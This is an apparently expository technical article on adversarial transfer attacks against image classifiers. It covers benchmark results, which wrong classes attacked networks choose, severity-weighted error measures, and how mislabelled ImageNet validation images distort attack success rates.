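| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 22.9% | 82.2% | 77.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained on several networks' examples | 20.4% | 70.7% | 63.2% |
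| ResNeXt-101 with denoising | 32.2% | 35.4% | 4.7% |

The correction is small for the 13 networks without a defence, and the attack's success rate is at least 81.5% on all of them. The correction can still change their ranking. NASNet-Large has a slightly lower error rate than ResNet-152, but the attack probably fooled NASNet-Large more often on the images it originally got right.

The correction matters much more for ResNeXt-101 with denoising. Its error rate of 35.4% is only 3.2 points higher than on the clean images, so nearly all of those errors may be unrelated to the attack. The clean error rates also depend on how Chen cropped and resized the images, and Chen warns that they may differ from those in the original papers. Some of the clean images are also mislabelled, so a correct output can count as an error.

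For both sets, Chen reports only whether the output differs from the label. Although the loss uses the second-ranked class throughout, these error rates don't measure how often the new class was the original runner-up.

### Transfer attacks in 2026

In 2023, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* compared more than 30 methods. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed over a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common conditions. Most of its tests use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a fixed set of 1,000 images, and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Untargeted attacks run for ten steps of 1.6/255 each.

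That budget is smaller than Chen's limit of 25.5, but the perturbations aren't necessarily smaller. Most of the attacks in the benchmark use only the sign of the gradient, so if every sign stays the same for ten steps, every pixel value moves by 16. That is more than twice the root mean square change at which Chen stopped.

The target models now include vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate. The table shows results for two older convolutional networks, two transformers (ViT and Swin) and an adversarially trained network.

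| Attack on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, the many-step fast gradient sign method | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM, the same with momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| SIM, which adds scaled copies of the picture | 70.2% | 52.1% | 24.5% | 43.5% | 40.8% |
| BFA, which attacks features inside the network | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% | 82.3% | 44.6% |
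| MEF, which looks for a broad region of high loss | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% |
| DRA, which first fine-tunes the surrogate | 96.8% | 95.0% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 70.8% |
| OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |

With momentum, each step also follows the directions of earlier steps, which keeps the attack from fitting the surrogate too closely. Much of the later progress also came from reducing this overfitting. Many of the strongest attacks average the gradient over transformed copies of the input or nearby points, so the perturbation depends less on details of one network at one exact input.

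Wang and colleagues define "attack success rate" as the share of all adversarial examples whose output differs from the label. Unlike Chen's comparison, this includes images that the target model got wrong before the attack. The difference seems to matter most for the adversarially trained network. Its rate is close to 40% under both weak and moderately strong attacks, and its lowest rate under any untargeted attack in the benchmark is 38.4%. This suggests a clean error rate of about 38%. If so, MI-FGSM's 40.6% could correspond to a success rate of about 4% on images the network originally got right, and OPS's 60.9% to about 37%.

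Wang and colleagues' benchmark doesn't include Attack on Attention, but a rough comparison is possible because both they and Chen tested the scaled-copies method (SIM). For transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, Chen measured 53.0% for PGD with scaled copies and 66.1% for Attack on Attention with scaled copies. Wang and colleagues measured 52.1% for SIM and more than 90% for the best attacks. The budgets and the selection of images differ, but Attack on Attention is probably well behind the best current attacks.

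Using heat maps alone doesn't guarantee that an attack transfers well. The benchmark includes Attention-guided Transfer Attack, which adds the difference between the heat maps of the original and the adversarial example to the usual loss. Its success rates on the four transformers were at most about 15%, similar to those of plain I-FGSM. Attacks that identify the internal features that matter most for the correct class did much better.

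The choice of surrogate still matters a lot. Attacking four convolutional networks at once instead of ResNet-50 alone raised the rate on ViT from 14.5% to 32.2% and on Swin from 28.1% to 65.3%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial training, which protects a network against direct attacks, can also make it a better surrogate for attacking other networks. Examples built on adversarially trained surrogates transferred better, both from convolutional networks to transformers and in the opposite direction.

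Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks transfer less well than older attacks that the newer attacks' inventors hadn't included in their comparisons. They recommend testing on different kinds of networks and saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing, because several studies had tested unrounded pixel values. They also point out that newer versions of the ResNets in a widely used software library are more robust than the old ones. A success rate on "ResNet-50" may therefore depend on which weights the researchers downloaded.

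Making another model output a chosen class is much harder than making it output any wrong class, even with 300 attack steps. One of the best targeted results came from L2T, which chooses its image transformations during the attack. It made ViT output the chosen class for 41.5% of the examples, while its untargeted version caused an error for 63.2%. On the adversarially trained network, the targeted rate was 0.2% and the untargeted rate was 48.6%.

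## The ImageNet transfer study: which wrong class other models choose

DAmageNet's error rates measure how often other networks misclassify the altered images, but not which wrong classes they output. Utku Ozbulak, Maura Pintor and colleagues studied those wrong classes in 2021, using different images, in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They built adversarial examples on one network and tested them on others. When an example changed a target model's prediction, the new class had been among that model's top five for the original image about 70% of the time.

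### Seven networks and 19,025 originals

The seven networks were AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two sizes of vision transformer, ViT-Base and ViT-Large. Each served as both a surrogate and a target model. From ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the researchers kept the 19,025 that all seven networks classified correctly, so every wrong output in the study is a change from a correct one. But these images are easier than average, since even AlexNet classifies them correctly.

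Ozbulak and colleagues used two attacks, PGD with 50 steps and Carlini-Wagner with κ = 20, to make the surrogate output a chosen class. They count a transfer as untargeted when the surrogate outputs the chosen class and the target model outputs a class that is neither the chosen one nor the correct one. They don't say how they picked the chosen classes.

The PGD budget of 38/255 is more than nine times the usual 4/255. Ozbulak and colleagues chose it to get many examples that transfer. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used budgets of at most 16/255 after their first comparison, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) give 16/255 and 32/255 as the standard limits for transfer attacks in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*.

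The two attacks produced 289,244 transferred examples, or about 15 per original image. The same original can be counted once for each combination of surrogate, target model and attack, so the examples are far from independent.

### How the target models had ranked the new class

| Attack | Transferred examples | New class in the top three | New class in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 173,549 | 59.5% | 71.5% |
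| Carlini-Wagner | 115,695 | 59.8% | 70.5% |
| Both | 289,244 | 59.6% | 71.1% |

The correct class always ranks first on these originals, so the top five contain four wrong classes. A wrong class drawn at random would be among those four 0.4% of the time.

The paper's text and table differ slightly. The text gives 215,717 examples in the top five, which would be 74.6% of the total, while the table gives 71.1%. The table's figure fits the separate figures for the two attacks, so 215,717 should probably be 205,717.

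Ozbulak and colleagues give no overall share for the runner-up alone. If models chose it at least as often as the third-ranked class, its share was between 29.8% and 59.6%. On Places365, where the attacker used the tested network's own gradients, untargeted FGSM gave similar results for ResNet-50, with 58.1% in second or third place and 73.9% in the top five.

The large PGD budget doesn't seem to explain the result, because the Carlini-Wagner attack, which keeps its perturbations small, gave nearly the same shares. The stopping rule may matter more. Ozbulak and colleagues checked after every step whether the image had become adversarial for the networks. If they saved the first version that fooled a target model, it had only just crossed one of that model's decision boundaries, and the nearest boundaries often belong to highly ranked classes.

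The shares also differ between networks. For pictures of living things, the top-five share was 86.8% for AlexNet, 70.8% for ResNet-50, 62.0% for ViT-Large and 55.6% for ViT-Base. These figures appear to refer to the target models. If so, the two vision transformers (ViT) output a class from outside their top five for the original image more often than AlexNet and ResNet-50 did.

### Dogs become other dogs

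ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning. Ozbulak and colleagues used the tree to count how often the new class belonged to the same group as the correct one. The chance column in the table below shows how often a randomly chosen wrong class would fall in the same group.

| Group | Classes | Stayed in the group | By chance | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
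| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 80.0% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% | 80.1% |
| Vegetables | 13 | 28.2% | 1.2% | 67.7% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

A picture of a canine can be misclassified as any of 129 other canine classes, while a picture of a feline has only 12 other feline classes. Canines are misclassified as other canines about 7 times as often as chance would predict, and felines as other felines about 43 times as often. The feline result is therefore better evidence that the new class tends to be similar to the old one, although the feline percentage is much lower. Canines also have a large effect on the overall results, since they make up 13% of the originals and 18% of the transferred examples.

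When images of mechanisms were misclassified, the new class was hardly ever another mechanism, but it was in the target model's top five for 63.8% of them. So a class can rank high without being close to the original class in the tree. A network may rank a class second because it looks similar to the first, or because the two objects often appear in the same photograph, like a sports car and its wheels.

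### Why different networks choose the same wrong class

Each target model has its own top five, so the ranks alone don't show whether two networks agree. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured agreement directly by building untargeted examples on VGG-16 from 100 originals and comparing the outputs of five networks in pairs. When both networks got an example wrong, they chose the same wrong class 13% to 40% of the time, depending on the pair. Two networks choosing at random among 999 wrong classes would agree 0.1% of the time. Two ResNets agreed most often, and ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet least often, though each percentage is rough with so few images.

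Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the decision boundaries. They changed a photograph of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, and recorded each network's output at every point. The region with the correct output had much the same outline for all five networks. Along the gradient, all three ResNets first switched to "orange". Farther from the original, even the ResNets output different classes from one another.

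The gradients of the five networks were almost at right angles, so no single direction is the most effective against all of them. Their decision boundaries can still be close together in many directions. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) found that the boundaries of different models are close even in directions unrelated to an attack.

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, studied when adversarial examples make two networks output the same wrong class. They used originals that both networks classified correctly and examples that had fooled the surrogate. They called an error by the target model a "same mistake" if it matched the surrogate's wrong class and a "different mistake" if it was another wrong class. On three datasets with ten classes each, most errors were same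 mistakes. Same mistakes were more common when the two networks' boundaries were closer, with correlations with distance stronger than −0.9.

However, different mistakes never disappeared. In one test, a single-step targeted attack caused different mistakes for around 20% of the examples even though the target model had the same design and initial weights as the surrogate. Larger perturbations caused same mistakes more often, but the share of different mistakes stayed about constant or rose.

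With ten classes, two networks that choose wrong classes at random agree one time in nine. Waseda and colleagues therefore repeated the test on photographs of 100 aircraft types, where chance agreement is about 1%. Under untargeted attacks, the networks still often chose the same wrong class. When targeted attacks were transferred from ResNet-18 to VGG-16, these shared mistakes made up 6% to 10% of the errors.

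### Patterns that people don't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) offers one explanation for these agreements. Pictures contain patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can change. The paper calls these patterns "non-robust features", and people generally can't interpret them. Networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns. If a perturbation adds "dog" patterns to a picture of a cat, several networks may output "dog".

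Waseda and colleagues extended this explanation to different mistakes. A perturbation might contain both "dog" and "frog" patterns, with one network relying more on the first and another on the second. They tested whether one perturbation can contain patterns of two classes:

1. Alter each training picture so that one network outputs a randomly chosen class and a second network outputs another randomly chosen class.
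2. Label the altered pictures with the first network's classes and train a new network on them. Do the same with the second network's classes.
3. Test the new networks on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

The labels are random, so a network can't predict them from the visible content of the altered pictures. A new network can therefore do well on ordinary pictures only if the perturbations contained real patterns of the labelled classes. When both attacked networks were ResNet-18s, the new networks reached 50% to 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

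Results for other pairs varied more. With ResNet-18 and VGG-16 as the attacked networks, a new ResNet-18 trained on VGG-16's classes reached only 10.2%, while a new VGG-16 trained on the same pictures reached 71.0%. This fits the idea that networks use the patterns differently, but it also means the patterns aren't equally useful to every network. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether other causes contribute.

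*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that such patterns are useful in general. It reports that they help mainly networks trained in the same way. It also reports that adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks trained in different ways, such as those trained on labels and those trained by contrastive learning, which compares pictures without using labels. The seven networks that Ozbulak and colleagues used are all classifiers trained on labels, so their errors may be more alike than those of a more varied set.

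### Why a chosen class rarely transfers

Two networks may often agree on a wrong class that nobody chose in advance, but getting both to output a class the attacker chose is much harder. For each of their 100 original images, Liu and colleagues chose by hand a class far from the correct one. The surrogate output the chosen class every time, but the other networks did so for only 0% to 4% of the examples. Larger perturbations hardly helped.

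Building the examples with four surrogates at once made a fifth network, not used to build them, output the chosen class much more often. It did so for 46% of the examples when it was ResNet-50, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. Waseda and colleagues found a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Adding DenseNet-121 to a ResNet-18 surrogate raised the number of same mistakes on VGG-16 from 426 to 842 out of 5,000, while different mistakes fell only from 250 to 216. The combined attack fooled ResNet-18 less often, perhaps because it relied less on patterns that only ResNet-18 uses.

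An untargeted attack succeeds when the picture leaves the region of the correct class, in any direction. A targeted attack has to reach one particular region out of 999, and that region can lie elsewhere in the attacked model than in the surrogate. Naseer and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of targeted attacks to their reliance on the surrogate's class boundaries. PGD examples computed on a VGG-19 surrogate made four other networks output the chosen class only 0.2% to 0.3% of the time. Naseer and colleagues trained a network to produce perturbations that give a picture the same internal features as pictures of the chosen class. This raised the rate on a WideResNet from 0.25% to 32.63%.

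The same difficulty may help explain the ranks in the study by Ozbulak and colleagues. A perturbation built to produce a distant class on the surrogate can lower the correct class's score on the target model without raising the chosen class's score enough. The target model then outputs one of its own next-best classes. Nobody seems to have tested this by tracking the target model's logits during the attack.

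The loss also contributes to the problem. In *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), Weng, Luo and colleagues followed 50 targeted examples on ResNet-50 and measured how far the target class's logit led those of the 20 highest other classes. With cross-entropy, the lead grew quickly for the first few steps and then stopped growing, but it kept growing with a loss that only raises the target class's logit. Far more of the examples made with that second loss transferred to VGG-16.

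Cross-entropy stops helping because, as in untargeted attacks, improbable classes have little influence on its gradient. With two classes and a lead of m logits, the losing class has the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

The losing class has a probability of 0.25% when the chosen class's logit leads by 6, and 0.005% when it leads by 10. The surrogate then gives almost all the probability to the chosen class, but a target model with slightly different boundaries may not. Weng and colleagues divided all logits by a constant before computing the cross-entropy. If the constant is 5, a lead of 10 becomes a lead of 2, and the losing class still has a probability of 12%. With constants of 5 and 20, the lead kept growing.

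Many of these attacks use only the sign of the gradient, so the gradient's small size can't be the full explanation. Dividing the logits also changes how much each wrong class influences the attack. Suppose the chosen class leads one class by 10 logits and another by 15. With ordinary cross-entropy, the closer class has about 148 times the influence of the other. After the logits are divided by 5, it has only 2.7 times the influence, so the attack tries to reduce both leads. This could help on a target model where the class that trailed by 15 is the runner-up.

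Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, add that earlier studies had often stopped their attacks after too few steps, and that simple attacks made other models output the chosen class surprisingly often when they ran for longer. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) tested randomly chosen target classes with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Fine-tuning the finished examples raised the success rate of a cross-entropy attack from 44.9% to 66.3% on DenseNet-121, but only from 3.9% to 13.6% on Inception-v3.

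The attacker's choice of target class also affects the success rate and the number of queries needed. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack that uses several surrogate models and a few queries to the target model. Against DenseNet-121 on 100 images, the attack always succeeded when targeting the runner-up class, with an average of 1.02 queries. When targeting the least likely class, it succeeded 97% of the time and needed an average of 2.20 queries.

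A class can be hard to reach for reasons other than its rank. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), five networks trained on CIFAR-100 misclassified 85% to 96% of the examples targeting "bicycle" as that class, but only 15% to 27% of those targeting "road". The suggested reason is that networks recognise some classes by colours or coarse patterns, which a small perturbation can't easily imitate.

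### Whether a similar wrong class counts as a success

Kurakin and colleagues had already complained about similar classes in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They considered untargeted attacks good enough for digits or CIFAR-10, where the classes are few and distinct. On ImageNet, such attacks could produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one breed of sled dog in place of another. They therefore introduced the least-likely-class method:

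1. Find the class with the lowest probability on the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for that class, and move every colour value by 1 out of 255 in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Bring any value that has left the budget or the range from 0 to 255 back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. With a budget of 16, the method takes 20 steps.

This method stopped Inception-v3 from outputting the correct class for most images, even with small perturbations. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that it fooled the network used to make the examples in more than 99% of cases, but suggests that the attacks best at fooling that network may transfer less well to other networks.

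Ozbulak and colleagues describe many of the transferred examples as plausible misclassifications and question whether these should count as successes for the attack. They ask whether confusing two brown dog breeds should be treated as seriously as misreading a road sign in front of a self-driving car.

But confusing the two breeds is still an error, even if an understandable one. All seven networks had told them apart on the original image, and the attacker's change gave them no good reason to switch. A measure of how stable a network's output is should count every such switch, except between pairs like "laptop" and "notebook", where the new label may be just as correct as the old one.

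How much harm an error does depends on the task. An app that counts dogs still counts correctly if it mistakes one breed for another. A mushroom guide could kill someone by confusing gyromitra, which is poisonous, with hen-of-the-woods, which is edible. Both are ImageNet classes in the same small group, fungi, so a rule that treated errors within a group as harmless would wrongly cover this one. Ozbulak and colleagues are right that a raw success rate is a poor measure of danger, but similarity between classes is also a poor measure of the harm in confusing them.

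### Measures that weight errors by severity

One proposal is to count only errors that cross from one group to another. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls these "hierarchical adversarial examples" and defines them using the broad and narrow labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Applying this rule to Ozbulak and colleagues' groups would reduce the 53,294 canine examples to 8,205, but the 2,814 mechanism examples only to 2,769. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of groups.

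Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, instead grade each mistake by its size. They find the lowest branching point that the correct class and the output share in a tree of life for 1,010 classes of plants and animals. The height of that point is the size of the mistake, and they average it over all misclassified pictures.

By this measure, an attack caused more errors, but their average severity barely changed. For one adversarially trained ResNet-18, 50-step PGD lowered accuracy from 31.40% to 12.33%, while the average severity of its mistakes went from 3.21 to 3.20. For the other five networks in the same comparison, the average changed by at most 0.05. Since the average leaves out correctly classified pictures, it can stay the same even when total harm increases. If correct outputs count as zero, the first network's average over all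 pictures rises from about 2.2 to 2.8.

Jeanneret and colleagues also designed attacks that use the tree. One tried to move the picture to a different branch, and it caused the most severe mistakes but succeeded least often. Another considered only fairly close relatives of the correct class and could lower accuracy more than PGD did. As a defence, they trained a network on broad groups first and narrower ones later. Accuracy under PGD rose from 12.33% to 13.36%, and the average severity of its mistakes fell from 3.20 to 3.06. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) has a similar aim, for both ordinary errors and errors under attack.

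These measures still equate severity with distance in a tree, but severity also depends on the task. Jeanneret and colleagues give the example of a surveillance system that labels what people are doing, where mistaking "playing" for "running" is harmless but mistaking "robbing" for "running" may not be. A measure of harm would need a score for each ordered pair of classes, and ImageNet has 999,000 such pairs.

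Most tests of transfer attacks still count any output that differs from the label as a success. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, for example, an attack succeeds whether the model classifies a sled dog as another breed of sled dog or as an airplane.

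## Relabelled ImageNet: finding originals with wrong labels

Attack success rates and error rates are both calculated as if the dataset's label were correct. But about one in nine ImageNet labels doesn't match anything in the picture. When the original has a wrong label, an attack can correct the network's mistake and still count as a success.

### What a wrong label does to the score

Take an invented photograph of a lemon with the label "orange", and two networks that rank the classes differently.

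| Class | Logit, network 1 | Logit, network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Orange (the label) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Lemon (the truth) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Banana | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Network 1's output matches the wrong label, so the test counts it as correct. If an attack switches the output to the runner-up, "lemon", the test records a successful attack even though the picture shows a lemon.

Network 2 correctly outputs "lemon" for an image mislabelled "orange", so the test counts an error. If an attack switches the output to the runner-up, "orange", the test counts it as correct, and the measured error rate falls even though the network is now wrong. A switch to "banana" would also make the network wrong, but the test would count an error both before and after the attack.

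The effect on network 2 depends on the attack. DeepFool starts from the network's own output, so it moves away from "lemon" and may well reach "orange". An attack that starts from the label is designed to lower the logit of "orange", which is already below that of "lemon". With the margin loss, it also raises the highest other logit, which is "lemon", so the network becomes more confident in the correct answer.

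With right labels included, there are four combinations. The counts below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet's validation images.

| Label | Output on the original | Images | What a switch to the runner-up can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same as the label | 35,160 (71.9%) | Make a right output wrong, which counts as a success |
| Right | Different | 8,340 (17.0%) | Make a wrong output right, which counts as a correct answer |
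| Wrong | Same as the label | 2,230 (4.6%) | Make a wrong output right, which counts as a success |
| Wrong | Different | 3,180 (6.5%) | Make a right output wrong, which counts as a correct answer |

*With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020) uses the name "hypocritical example" for a small perturbation that makes a model's output match the label of a picture it had misclassified, because this makes a flawed model look good. The new output is correct if the label is right, but if the label is wrong, the perturbation can replace a correct answer with an incorrect one.

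In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 103 classifiers on the ImageNet validation images and compared the labels with a recent relabelling. Guo's figures imply that about 6% of the images ResNet-50 classifies "correctly" have a wrong label. These images are part of the denominator of any attack success rate on ResNet-50, and they can shift that rate by at most 6 percentage points. For example, if an attack succeeds on 20% of the images with right labels and 60% of those with wrong ones, the measured rate is 22.4%.

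Networks with high ImageNet accuracy can repeat wrong labels even more often. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation images of 625 classes. EVA-02, a very accurate network trained on ImageNet, matched the old labels on 90.1% of these images, but matched both the old and the new labels on only 84.4%. In the 5.7% where it matched only the old label, it repeated a label that the annotators had rejected. These were about 61% of the images that had a wrong label and showed at least one ImageNet class. For GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that depends less on ImageNet's labels, the figure is about 38%. Attacks on the most accurate ImageNet networks may therefore be wrongly credited more often for changes that correct the network's output.

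### Why ImageNet's labels go wrong

ImageNet's makers searched the web for each class name and then asked paid online workers whether the pictures showed that class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* explains that the workers saw one proposed label at a time and didn't know the other classes. Someone who doesn't know that ImageNet has 24 terrier classes can easily accept one terrier under another's name. Wrong labels therefore tend to name something similar to the object in the picture, and similar classes tend to rank close together in a network's output.

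The workers were also told to ignore other objects. In a recheck of 10,000 validation images, 2,156 showed several objects. For 650 of these, most annotators chose a class other than the label as the main object. Such a label correctly names something in the picture, but there is no obvious reason why a network would rank it first.

### Confident learning

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so it helps if a network can first pick out the suspicious ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed a method for this. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten datasets, including ImageNet's validation images:

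1. Get a network's probabilities for pictures it has not trained on. One way is to split the pictures into parts, train on all but one part, predict that part, and repeat until every picture has a prediction.
2. Compute a threshold for each class. The threshold for "lemon" is the average probability of "lemon" over all pictures with the label "lemon".
3. For each picture, find the classes whose probability reaches their own threshold, and take the most probable of them. If it differs from the label, count the picture as a likely error of that type, such as "labelled orange, probably lemon".
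4. Scale the counts to the number of pictures with each label, and add up the likely errors to estimate the number of wrong labels.
5. Rank all pictures by the probability of the label minus the highest other probability, and flag the estimated number of pictures from the bottom of the ranking.
6. Have people check the flagged pictures.

The thresholds correct for networks that are more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for "orange" and 0.6 for "lemon". A picture labelled "orange" with probabilities of 0.30 for "orange" and 0.65 for "lemon" counts as a likely error. If the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.55, neither class reaches its threshold, so step 3 doesn't count the picture, although the network still outputs "lemon".

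On ImageNet, the method flagged 5,440 images. Five online workers saw each one beside example pictures of the labelled class and the class the network suggested. They could choose either class, both or neither. Under the stated rule, an image counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the label alone or "both", but the published total also includes images where most workers chose "both".

 

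This check confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. Most workers chose the suggested class as the replacement for 1,428 of them, "both" for 597 and "neither" for 293. The other 598 had no majority. The 597 images with both classes aren't strictly mislabelled, because the label names something in the picture.

The method can easily miss a wrong label when the network also predicts it. The probabilities came from a ResNet-50, and a typical ResNet-50 predicts a class other than the label on nearly 12,000 of the 50,000 images. Step 5 ranks all of these below the images where the prediction matches the label, so the 5,440 flagged images should all be ones where the two differed. The results on other networks fit this. On the 1,428 images with an agreed replacement, 34 networks predicted the original wrong label only 6.5% to 19.6% of the time, while Guo's figures imply that ResNet-50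 predicts about 41% of all wrong labels.

Experts then reviewed a sample of 1,934 images, including 1,000 that the method had not flagged. They found problems with 16% of the unflagged images, which led Northcutt and colleagues to estimate that about 20% of all validation labels are wrong. But more than half of the unflagged images with problems showed both classes. Counting only images whose label the experts rejected lowers the overall estimate to about 9%.

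One ResNet-50 repeated the wrong label on 13.5% of the 1,428 images, but it ranked the replacement label below fifth on only 1.5%. So when it repeated a wrong label, it ranked the replacement second to fifth at least 88% of the time. Attacks often end in one of those runner-up classes, so many attacks counted as successes on such images could be changing a wrong label to the right one. However, a network suggested the replacement labels, which makes them more likely to rank high.

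### Area Under the Margin

Confident learning uses a network's predictions after training. Area Under the Margin, or AUM, instead follows the logits during training. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, compute the margin of the labelled class after each epoch, which is one pass through the training data, and average it over all T epochs. With M_t for the margin after epoch t,

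AUM = (M_1 + M_2 + … + M_T) / T

If the lemon labelled "orange" is a training picture, it pulls the network towards "orange", but the correctly labelled lemons pull the network towards "lemon" for all similar pictures, including this one. "Lemon" therefore has the higher logit for most of training, though the network may eventually memorise the wrong label. If the margin goes from −4 to −3, −2, 0 and finally +1, the AUM is −1.6, although the final margin looks normal.

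M_t is the same margin that attacks reduce. The untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack lowers it by changing the picture while the network stays fixed, whereas AUM records it for an unchanged picture as the network trains. A low margin can mean that a picture is easy to attack, hard to classify or wrongly labelled. The originals that need the smallest perturbations may therefore be mislabelled more often than the others, although Pleiss and colleagues didn't test this with attacks.

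To decide how low is too low, they add pictures that are certain to have a wrong label:

1. Move a random sample of the training pictures to a new, meaningless class. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this would take about 1,280 pictures, roughly as many as a real class has.
2. Train the network, but stop before the first planned cut in the learning rate, when it has not yet memorised the hardest pictures.
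3. Find the AUM value that 99% of the pictures in the meaningless class stay below.
4. Flag every other picture whose AUM is at or below that value.
5. Repeat with a different random sample, in order to check the pictures used in the first one.

The two shortened training runs together take about as long as one normal run. In a test on CIFAR-10, Pleiss and colleagues replaced 20% of the labels at random. A network trained on all the pictures had a test error of 25.0%. Removing the flagged pictures before training reduced the error to 9.8%, close to the 9.0% of a network trained only on correctly labelled pictures.

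Real label errors are probably harder to find than random ones, because the wrong class often resembles the right one. Hard pictures are also a problem. In a similar test on CIFAR-100, up to 40% of correctly labelled pictures had a negative AUM. The method also works only on pictures the network trains on, which is a more basic limitation for ImageNet's validation images. It would suit the 2019 release of DAmageNet better, because Chen built that set from training images.

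### ReaL and ReImageNet

Two groups have had people relabel the whole validation set. *Are we done with ImageNet?* introduced the first relabelling, ReaL ("Reassessed Labels"), and Volkov and colleagues made the second, ReImageNet. Guo calculated the shares of wrong labels shown in the table.

| | ReaL (2020) | ReImageNet (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Five online raters per task | Seven trained annotators |
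| Task | Accept or reject up to eight proposed classes | Draw a box around each noticeable object and name its class |
| Images that people rechecked | 24,889 | All 50,000 |
| Images left without any class | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| Images with several classes | 14.9% | 33.3% |
| Wrong labels | 15.7% | 11.1% |

For ReaL, six networks proposed classes for each image, and the original label was always among the options. On 256 images that experts had labelled, the proposals included 97.1% of the experts' classes. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each class, and a statistical model combined their answers, giving less weight to unreliable raters. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth rater because the online raters often lacked the expertise to identify them.

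If all the networks agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without a human check. This saved about half of the work, but it missed images where every network repeated a wrong label. ReaL may also reject some correct labels. With a simple majority vote, the raters accepted only 71.8% of the classes that experts had accepted. The statistical model did better, but it used the same raters' answers.

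ReImageNet's annotators worked through groups of related classes, with a median of seven classes per group. Before labelling a group, they studied its pictures and wrote down what each class really contained. They could see boxes proposed by a detector and the 20 most likely classes according to another model, and they could mark an object as "not sure". One picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" turned out to show a sidewinder, a very similar American snake, after a reverse image search traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

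The annotators weren't experts on most animals, and the models' suggestions may have influenced them. In an earlier stage of the project, Kisel and colleagues had the annotators recheck difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with their new labels. In about half the cases, the annotators either replaced their answer with GPT-4o's or added GPT-4o's answer to their own. Volkov and colleagues therefore began a second pass over all the images, using suggestions from newer models, and this pass was still under way when they published.

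Their own figure for wrong labels is about 12%. Guo's 11.1% is probably lower because it leaves out the roughly 2% of images with an unsure annotation. By Volkov and colleagues' counts, nearly a third of the mislabelled images show no ImageNet class, so an attack on those images can only replace one wrong class with another.

### How far the two relabellings agree

ReaL and ReImageNet agree for 86% of the images on whether the original label is right. The detailed counts look less reassuring:

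| | Right in ReaL | Wrong in ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| Right in ReImageNet | 39,054 | 4,448 |
| Wrong in ReImageNet | 2,402 | 3,008 |

Most of the agreement between the two relabellings is on labels that both accept. If each had rejected the same number of labels as it did, but at random, they would still agree on about 77% of the images. Of the 9,858 labels that at least one relabelling rejects, both reject only 31%. The total number of wrong labels is therefore more certain than whether any particular image's label is wrong.

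If 11.1% of the labels are wrong, a set made from all 50,000 validation images, such as the 2020 release of DAmageNet, has about 5,500 mislabelled originals. The number could be as low as about 3,000 if only the labels that both relabellings reject are wrong, or as high as about 10,000 if all the disputed labels are wrong too.

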